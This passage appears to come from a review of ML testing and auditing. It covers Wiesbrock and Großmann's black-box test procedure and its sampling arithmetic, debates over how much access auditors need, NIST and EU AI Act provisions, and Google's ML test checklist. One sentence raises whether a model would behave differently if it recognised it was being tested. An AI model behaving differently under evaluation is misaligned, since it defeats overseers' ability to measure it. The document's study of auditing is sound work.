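Most of these documents organise a tester's decisions. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, propose something closer to a recipe. Their tester needs no access to the training data or the parameters, only a way to run the model, a description of its operating environment and the error rate that the developer claims. For the car park, the procedure would work like this:

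1. The tester lists the features of the environment that matter and their possible values, such as day or night, dry or wet, and empty bay, car, van or motorcycle. Wiesbrock and Großmann call this an ontology.
2. Each combination of values forms a group, such as motorcycles on wet nights.
3. The tester estimates how often each group occurs. Some features depend on each other, since fewer people ride motorcycles in the rain, so multiplying the separate frequencies would give too many motorcycles on wet nights.
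4. The tester draws groups at random according to these estimates, and finds or creates a labelled picture for each.
5. The tester runs the model, counts the failures and compares the result with the developer's claim.

The probability model behind this is simple. If group *i* makes up a share φᵢ of real use and the model fails on a share pᵢ of its pictures, then:

total failure rate = φ₁p₁ + φ₂p₂ + φ₃p₃ + …

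This weighting gave 11% for the car park model's new site. The procedure's advantage is that the tester has to write down the assumed mix of cases, so somebody who knows the site can object to it.

The formula also requires the model to be equally likely to fail on every picture in a group. If the model fails more often under dim lamps than under bright ones, the "night" group is too broad, and the tester should split it. As before, this depends on somebody suspecting that the lamps' brightness matters.

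Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate how many tests are needed to check a developer's claimed failure rate. In their example, the developer claims a rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. The tester must run at least 9,326 tests and can accept the claim if no more than 513 of them fail. The procedure is meant to reject a false claim at least 80% of the time and confirm a true one 80% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard for a system that could injure someone.

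The test in this example is even looser than intended. Its limit of 513 failures is 5.5% of 9,326, so a model with a true failure rate of 5.5% would pass about half the time. By a binomial calculation, the true failure rate would have to be about 5.7% for the test to reject the model four times in five. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time would almost always pass.

That number of tests covers only one group. Three kinds of light, three of weather and four of bay contents would make 36 groups and require about 336,000 tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore suggest starting with a small random sample, then running most of the remaining tests on groups that are common and have uncertain results.

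Under Neyman allocation, the usual rule for this, a tester would take about 800 of 1,000 pictures at night for the new site. The 95% margin on the 11% would be about 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 for an even split. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the rule's square root. A tester who followed it would take about 940 pictures at night and get a margin no better than with an even split, so testers should use the textbook version.

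### What the experiments showed

Wiesbrock and Großmann first tried combinatorial testing, a common method from ordinary software testing, on a model that detects objects in photographs. The method uses a small test set that must include every pair of feature values at least once, or every set of three or four, so rare combinations appear about as often as common ones. The test set resembled the model's training data less as this requirement became stricter, and the results did not reproduce the developer's figure.

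This is a fair objection to using combinatorial tests to estimate an error rate, but not to using them to look for failures, because a rare combination may reveal a dangerous fault. Rostamzadeh and colleagues make a related point when they recommend testing how a model works with other components, since errors can compound in ways that separate tests don't show.

The second experiment used a model that recognises attributes of pedestrians. The developer's figure for its accuracy was about 95.5%. When every combination of attributes was equally common, the test gave a clearly different figure. Matching how often each attribute occurs brought the result much closer to the developer's. It made little difference whether the frequencies came from the dataset or from the researchers' own estimates, based on public statistics and experience. Including the links between attributes brought the result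 even closer to the developer's figure.

These results show that the sampling method works when other conditions are favourable. The researchers took all the test pictures from the training data, so they didn't test how the model handles new pictures. They also counted agreement with the developer's figure as success, but an independent test is most useful when that figure is wrong. A better experiment would test whether the procedure reveals the true error rate of a model whose developer used an unrepresentative test set.

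In a joint project on railways, Wiesbrock and Großmann planned to generate scenes along the track in a 3D simulator. Because the simulator places every object, the correct answers are available, which solves the oracle problem for these images. The result depends on how closely the simulated scenes resemble what a train's cameras record.

The procedure does not cover generative systems or models that learn by trial and error. For the leave assistant, the tester could still estimate how often employees ask about each kind of leave. But no short list of features captures all the ways they might phrase a question, and somebody would have to decide whether each answer was acceptable.

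### How much access an auditor needs

Wiesbrock and Großmann accept the lack of inside access and work within that limit, while Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The two positions are compatible if the auditor's question is clear. To check whether a model is wrong on 5% of pictures at a particular site, an auditor mainly needs fresh, representative pictures and correct labels, and inside access would do little to improve the estimate.

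An auditor needs more than black-box access to find out why a model fails, whether it would behave differently if it recognised a test, or whether it has rare but catastrophic failures. Even with white-box access, a search for such failures that finds none doesn't prove that the model is safe.

Documents can matter as much as parameters. In the pedestrian experiment, for example, nobody could interpret the result properly without knowing that the test pictures came from the training data.

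Developers have reasons to limit access to a model's parameters and training data. Anyone who copies the parameters can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a competitor could use the parameters to avoid much of the cost of building a similar model. Training data may contain personal information or trade secrets. Each outside auditor also adds another chance of a leak.

Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can use white-box methods without taking the parameters away. A developer could let them run these methods through a controlled interface, or have them work on its premises on secure computers, with contracts that penalise leaks. These measures deal with much of the security problem, but the developer still controls the time, tools and records available to auditors. METR worked under such limits when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

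The EU's AI Act gives public authorities stronger rights than a private auditor normally has. They can demand a high-risk system's documentation, training data and test data. They can obtain its source code if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Requiring authorities to try less intrusive methods first is reasonable for routine checks, but they could lose valuable time this way after a serious incident.

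### A general procedure or a general process

Wiesbrock and Großmann want a test that specifies how many cases to run and how many failures to accept. NIST's outline is based on the view that test methods must vary with the system and the purpose. The first approach gives results that another tester can repeat, and the second can cover systems as different as a chatbot and a camera.

The black-box procedure supports NIST's position more than its aim would suggest. Its arithmetic is general, but testers have to determine the features, their frequencies, the labels and the acceptable error rate for each particular use. Two testers could follow it correctly at the same car park and get different results because only one treated dim lamps as a separate group. They could at least find the disagreement by comparing their lists.

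A purely general process has the weakness that the Johner Institute identified. Few people would disagree with an instruction to use suitable data and justify the choice, but a company could comply by writing a good justification for poor data.

A standard can still specify some steps for almost every system. A team can set the passing score before seeing the results, keep some test data away from the developers, report the uncertainty in the score, test the scoring program, and repeat the tests after a change. These steps don't depend on what the system does, and another person can check whether the team took them.

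Further detail is easier to agree on within one field, as the rules for automated driving and medical devices show, because the systems do similar jobs and the likely harms are better known. Even there, regulators have relied heavily on evidence that each manufacturer assembles for its own product. A universal set of minimum steps looks achievable, but a universal procedure that also supplied the test cases and the pass mark looks out of reach. The minimum steps alone would be stricter than what many of the interviewed teams do.

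### Whether following a standard finds more faults

There is little evidence, and the most direct comes from Google's checklist. When Breck and colleagues went through it with 36 teams, one team discovered that a 1,000-line file that created its model's inputs had no tests. Another realised that it would not notice if its worldwide service began giving poor predictions in one country. A third had assumed that a speech system couldn't be biased because it received only sound waves. When the interviewers asked how well the system worked for speakers of African American English, the team agreed that it had not considered this.

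These are real gaps, and the questions clearly helped people notice them. But the people who wrote the checklist also conducted the interviews, and they had no comparison group. A conversation with any experienced outsider might have revealed the same problems. They also didn't measure whether teams with higher scores had fewer failures in live use.

The interviews suggest that tools affect practice at least as much as written rules. Many teams tried a new model on a small share of live traffic before releasing it fully, usually because their release software made this easy. One team without such software found its only attempt so painful that it vowed never to try again. Breck and colleagues also scored an imaginary system built on Google's TFX platform. The system rated "reasonably tested" using only the platform's standard features and recommendations.

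Researchers could evaluate a standard the way they already evaluate test suites, by planting faults. They would give several teams the same systems with the same hidden faults, ask a random half of the teams to follow the standard, and count the faults each half found in the same number of hours. The systems should be of several kinds, since a method that works on one may not transfer to another, as happened with Chen's checks for scoring programs. Researchers should also record false alarms and the time spent on paperwork, because paperwork that takes up testing hours could leave a team finding fewer faults than before.
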